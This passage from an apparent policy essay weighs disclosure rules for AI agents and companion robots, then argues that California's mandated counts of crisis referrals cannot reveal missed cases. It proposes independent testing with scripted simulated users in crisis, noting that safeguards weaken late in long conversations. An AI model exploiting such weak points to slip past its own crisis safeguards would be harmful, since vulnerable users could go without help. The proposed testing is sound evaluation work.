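The other main objection is that disclosure changes little. The experiments described earlier support this to some extent, and most owners of companion robots already know what they own. Defenders of disclosure can answer that people have a right to know what they are talking to, even if it doesn't change their minds. This argument is strongest for phone calls and messages, where someone may mistake an AI for a person. A notice about whose interests an agent serves is more useful, because it can change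 what people tell the agent.

Published figures may not show whether crisis protocols work. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A company that reports 900 referrals may have missed 100 people in danger or 9,000, and a rise to 1,200 the next year could mean better detection or more users in crisis. The law limits the reports to listed items, so the state would have to amend it to require a missed-case rate. Independent testers could estimate that rate by sending scripted messages from simulated users in crisis, including some late in long conversations, where OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards weaken.
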